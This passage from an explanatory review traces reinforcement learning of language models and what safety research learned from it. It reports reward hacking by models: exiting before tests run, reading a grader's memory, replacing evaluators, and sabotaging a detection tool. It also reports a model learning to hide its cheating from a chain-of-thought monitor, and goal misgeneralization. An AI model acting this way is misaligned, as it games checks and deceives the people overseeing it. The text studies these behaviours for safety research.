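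They looked for evidence in two of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RL against a reward model. Christiano considered the improvement from the first to the second modest, but OpenAI may also have changed other things, such as the data. The reader pointed to the erratic behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was apparently built without RLHF, though this was a guess. Another reader thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

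The published experiments count somewhat against Christiano's claim that imitation worked nearly as well as RL. Labelers preferred InstructGPT about 73 percent of the time over a baseline that had only imitated human answers, and Stiennon and colleagues' small model beat a model ten times its size trained by imitation. But neither experiment measured how much customers would pay for the difference or compared RL with imitating only the highest-rated answers.

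The two sides agreed that $10 billion was perhaps 2 to 5 percent of total yearly investment, but they differed more on its effects. Christiano thought that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while the reader estimated eight to sixteen. Christiano also made a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had saved the field only a few days. He argued that other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became commercially important. That limits the harm his work could have done, but also its benefit, because without it safety researchers would still have had a working version to study somewhat later.

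This dispute complicates the charge of delay. If preference training sped up product development, starting it on text in 2017 might have done so sooner. The charge is stronger for research that would have made language models easier to understand or test without making them much more useful, and few safety researchers were doing such research in 2019.

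## Reinforcement learning of language models and the early findings, 2022 to 2026

When Hendrycks and Woodside complained in 2022 that safety researchers had put too much effort into RL, the most capable AI systems learned nearly everything by predicting text. Developers used RL at the end of training to make the systems' answers more to people's liking. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and reported that it had trained the model with large-scale RL. Other developers followed and also used RL to train language models as agents that write software and operate other programs. The leading systems had become RL agents, though of a kind few people had pictured in 2017.

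### Training on answers a program can check

In preference training, the reward comes from a model of human judgments. The newer method uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known solutions or code that has to pass tests. Researchers call it RL with verifiable rewards, and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives its simplest reward as

$$R(y, y^*) = \mathbf{1}[y \equiv y^*]$$

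which is 1 if the model's answer $y$ matches the reference answer $y^*$ and 0 otherwise.

In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and training compares the attempts with one another. Attempt $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the model gets two of eight attempts right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

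Reinforcement learning (RL) of language models needs a model that can already do the task some of the time. DeepMind's Atari agent could start with random weights because moving the joystick at random earned its first points. But in an exercise from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the right answer is a string of 12 digits, each a 1 or a 2. Someone who knew the format and guessed would be right once in 4,096 tries, and a network with random weights would hardly ever produce the format. A language model that can read the instructions gets some attempts right, which gives RL something to reinforce.

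The exercise also includes a deliberately poor checker that tests only the last two digits, so an answer with the wrong first ten digits can earn the same reward as a correct one. If a group contains four correct answers and four of these hacks, all eight rewards are 1, all the advantages are zero, and training doesn't favor the correct answers.

*Soft-SVeRL* describes verifiable rewards as reliable and "not directly manipulable by the policy". This description is reasonable when a program compares a number with a reference answer, but less so when the model writes code that runs on the same computer as its tests.

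### Reward hacking in reasoning models

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described reward hacking during this kind of training in "Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation". Their model had to write code that passed a set of tests. It learned to cheat on many tasks by making the program exit before all the tests had run, or by raising an exception that caused the tests to be skipped. A language model monitoring the first one's chain of thought caught about 95 percent of these hacks, while one that saw only its actions caught about 60 percent. Baker and colleagues then tried subtracting reward whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat in the reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it in its chain of thought.

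METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, found the same behavior in a finished model. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focused on OpenAI's o3. When asked to make a piece of code run fast, o3 wrote a program that searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the step that made the timer accurate. On another task, it replaced the evaluator with one that always gave a perfect score. This came close to the control over a reward channel that Krakovna had not yet seen in 2019, although the score came from a test and was not a training reward. METR treated the behavior as evidence of what o3 had learned to do in training, when a high score did earn reward.

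The rate of reward hacking varied with the task. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks, but in over 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task it did so in every run. The RE-Bench tasks were harder, and o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to get around. Seeing it may also have prompted o3 to try. METR thought its figures might be too low, because each of its two methods for finding suspicious runs missed cases that the other caught.

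When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the fast code fitted the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference, and it hacked in 14 of 20 runs in which the prompt said that scientists would rely on the result. METR admitted that those prompts were contrived and that o3 might behave differently if the stakes seemed real. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a week-long course project, o3 hacked in 10 of 10 runs, but in 3 of 10 when the prompt described the situation more fully, though the size of that drop is uncertain because the samples were small.

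These cases don't show whether RL caused the cheating, since a model could also have learned to cheat from human text. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four openly available models with versions of the same models after RL. They built eight settings, each with a loophole. In one, the model is a sales agent that can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, the model must summarize a set of files, one of which is empty, and the grading program checks only that every summary exists and has the right format.

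All four models gamed their tasks more often after RL, by between 32 and 170 percent. These increases are relative, so a model that had cheated in 10 percent of runs would cheat in 27 percent after an increase of 170 percent. Averaged across models, the rate rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and by 43 percent in the others, which fits the models' training, largely on mathematics and code. The model with the smallest increase had already learned to imitate the reasoning of RL-trained models.

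This is the best evidence that RL itself increases specification gaming, but part of the effect may come from the models' greater ability. Some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that more capable agents did worse at the intended task under several flawed rewards. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the models had learned particular exploits in training or a general style of reasoning that finds them. Forbidding the specific exploit in the prompt lowered the rate for nearly every model, but developers can only forbid exploits they have thought of.

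In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL", a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with RL on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models and knew were vulnerable to cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in tests that had nothing to do with passing coding tests. When asked to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12 percent of runs.

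Anthropic had chosen the vulnerable tasks and supplied the tricks, so the 12 percent is not an estimate for any product. The most surprising result was that when the training prompt said cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much but its other bad behavior fell by 75 to 90 percent, even though the reward was identical. The agent steering the boat in CoastRunners could not have shown a similar effect, because it did not represent circling the lagoon as cheating and so could not generalize from it.

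By June 2026 cheating was making it harder to measure what models could do. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) when they were excluded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that the model sometimes cheated on tasks.

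METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehavior was so easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. It credited OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, the practice Baker and colleagues had warned about. It also said that a later model with far fewer visible problems might be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

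### Goals that generalize wrongly

In 2019 Hubinger and his coauthors had no experimental evidence for their argument about learned goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues including Orseau, provided an example in CoinRun, the platform game that OpenAI's interpretability researchers had also used. The paper appeared at a leading conference in 2022.

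The agent starts at the left of each level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward function had been correct on every training level, but on those levels it did not distinguish getting the coin from going right.

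The gridworld agents that ran into lava in 2017 had failed differently, because they could no longer do anything sensible on the new map. Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that separates the two. They compared two explanations of a path $\tau$, one in which an agent pursues some reward function $R$ and one in which an arbitrary policy $d$ happens to produce it:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\quad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

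Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward function or policy. A goal has generalized wrongly if the agent earns little reward in the new setting but the first number is, on average, larger than the second. For example, a path of 20 moves with two choices at each has a probability of about one in a million if all policies are equally likely. If an agent with one of 100 equally likely goals would take exactly that path, the probability is at least one in 100, and the path counts as goal-directed.

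Other games gave similar results. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze during training still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior, but this fix requires the designer to know which two things the training levels fail to separate.

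*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a similar experiment on language models. The researchers turned school math problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models with RL on 1,266 of them, always with the correct answer as option A. They then shuffled the options on 135 new questions. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82 to 31 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and it chose A 94 percent of the time. Larger models in another family, Qwen2.5, kept most of their accuracy.

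Some of the models worked out the right number but still chose A. For one Qwen model, a program that compared numbers found this in 19 percent of answers, while a language model judge found it in 66 percent, so the true rate is unclear. The habit also spread to other subjects. In a test with a single question, the most affected model picked a harmful act 84 percent of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B, so it was choosing by position rather than by harmfulness. After further training on shuffled questions, some models recovered, but others still favored A outside mathematics.

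The reward here resembles CoinRun's, since both were right on every example but failed to rule out a shortcut. "Always answer A" is less clearly a goal, because choosing A takes no skill, whereas the CoinRun agent had to overcome obstacles to reach the wrong place. It would be more worrying if a model carried out a long and difficult task in pursuit of the wrong goal.

Researchers still use small agents for this problem, because they can prove things about them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over levels, with training that looks for

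$$\min_\pi \max_{\ell} \left[ V^*_\ell - V^\pi_\ell \right]$$

where $V^*_\ell$ is the best possible return on level $\ell$ and $V^\pi_\ell$ is what the agent gets. If the coin is out of place in 1 percent of levels, an agent that ignores it there loses only 0.1 points on average, so training that is nearly but not quite optimal may never correct it. On the worst level it loses all 10, which the second objective cannot overlook. In grid environments, existing methods based on this objective resisted the problem better, though they did not always find the best policy.

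### The old gridworlds with new agents

Gallego's *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (April 2026) tested two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on five of DeepMind's gridworlds without changing the models' weights. Each model received a description of the grid and an instruction to reach the target efficiently, then wrote out a complete list of moves. After every three episodes, it read what had happened and rewrote its own rules for the next round, for three rounds in total.

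In the main condition, the model also received a warning after each dangerous step, without an explanation. In a second condition it saw only its reward, and in a third it kept the original instruction throughout. The table gives median hidden scores in the last round:

| Grid | Claude, fixed instruction | Claude, reward only | Claude, warnings | Gemini, fixed instruction | Gemini, reward only | Gemini, warnings |
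|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box (side effects) | 38 | 35 | 43 | 35 | 35 | 43 |
| Off switch | 38 | 38 | 42 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Absent supervisor | 17 | 17 | 25 | 17 | 41 | 41 |
| Boat race | 20 | −10 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Whisky | −4 | 44 | 44 | −4 | 44 | 44 |

In the box grid, both models failed in the same way as the 2017 agents, by pushing the box into the corner to save two steps. With warnings, they found the detour within nine episodes, whereas the 2017 agents did not find it in a million steps of training. The comparison favors the language models, however, because Gallego computed the warnings from the hidden score, and the earlier agents received no information about that score. The setup is closer to OpenAI's Safety Gym.

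Gallego concluded that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. The box grid gives this some support, since Claude's hidden score fell from 38 to 35 as its visible reward rose from 44 to 45. The boat race, his most dramatic case, is weaker evidence. Claude's hidden score there was 20 with the fixed instruction and −10 after reflection, but its visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, which indicates confusion rather than reward hacking. The reward-only models also read "No safety warnings" after every episode, including the dangerous ones, which may have encouraged them. Gallego writes that both models reached 41 in the absent-supervisor grid, but his table gives Claude a median of 25.

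The wording of the task probably explains some of the differences between studies. Claude and Gemini drank the whisky when given only the fixed instruction, which offered 5 points for drinking it and asked for efficiency. Çağatan and Zhao, whose prompts did not explain the rewards or the goal, found that their four models nearly always did well in the whisky grid. The same models did badly on the shifted lava maps, as the 2017 agents had.

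In the off-switch grid, a model can score well without learning to let people interrupt it. When given warnings, Claude stopped pressing the button that disables the interruption and wrote itself a rule that the button was a hazard. It had learned to avoid a cell, and its rule had nothing to do with letting people stop it. One of Çağatan and Zhao's models got a nearly perfect hidden score because it mistook the interruption cell for an object to collect and walked into it.

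The theory of interruption is less useful for language models, because developers generally train them with reinforcement learning methods that adjust the policy directly, which Orseau and Armstrong's proofs do not cover. Before reinforcement learning, a language model has also been trained on a great deal of text about machines being switched off. The general worry that an agent will resist being stopped still applies.

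### What did not carry over

Methods that store a value for every situation were the first to become impractical for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about $10^{47}$ texts only ten fragments long, too many for any agent to visit each one repeatedly, as the early proofs required.

Side-effect penalties were also hard to apply, because nobody can simulate what a company's emails and files would look like if an agent had done nothing. Instead, studies of reward hacking since 2025 have mostly used plain-language instructions, monitors that read the agent's reasoning, and repairs to the grading program.

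The early work also assumed an agent with no information about what people want. METR noted that the CoastRunners agent had none, whereas a language model can usually describe what its user would object to. Inverse reward design and much of the work on learning from comparisons aimed to give machines that information. Language models now get much of it from text but do not reliably act on it.

Competence can make it harder for an agent to learn safe behavior. Çağatan and Zhao trained small language models on the grids with RL and concluded that the models already played well enough to settle on a rewarding strategy before finding the safe one. An agent trained from scratch explores more, if only because it doesn't yet know what to do.

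### Vindication or a second education

Few people have claimed outright that the return of RL vindicates the researchers who studied game-playing agents. The 2026 position paper that treats the failures of AI agents as old RL problems comes closest. A forum post from around December 2024, *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, made the main argument for this view without mentioning gridworlds, and it is close to what safety researchers believed about agents in 2016. The post argued that training a model only to imitate text does little to reward planning ahead or surpassing people, whereas RL for solving hard problems rewards both. It added that because this RL training rewards only the final result, nobody can trust the chain of thought to reflect how the model reached it.

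One reader answered that RL had made the problem easier. For a given level of ability, he preferred a weaker text model that reasons at length in words people can read to a stronger one that does everything internally. He thought RL was worse for safety only because "it works better". The author replied that the level of ability should not be taken as given, because the first priority should be to avoid dangerous levels. Later studies partly support both views. Monitors catch a great deal by reading the reasoning, but Baker and colleagues showed that training can remove this advantage.

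The earlier researchers predicted that reward hacking would get worse as systems improved, and there is a strong case that they were right. Researchers still use their vocabulary and still keep a second, hidden score. But the prediction did not come only from their agents. The early case most like o3's behavior came from evolutionary search, when GenProg deleted its answer files.

Those who think the lessons had to be learned again can cite the remedies. Nobody working on Atari in 2017 could have discovered that telling a model it may cheat limits the damage that cheating does to its other behavior, or that punishing a model for the intentions it states teaches it to stop stating them, because both findings depend on a system that reads and writes. A researcher who had spent those years on gridworlds would have recognized the problem in 2025 sooner than most, but would still have needed new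 experiments to address it.
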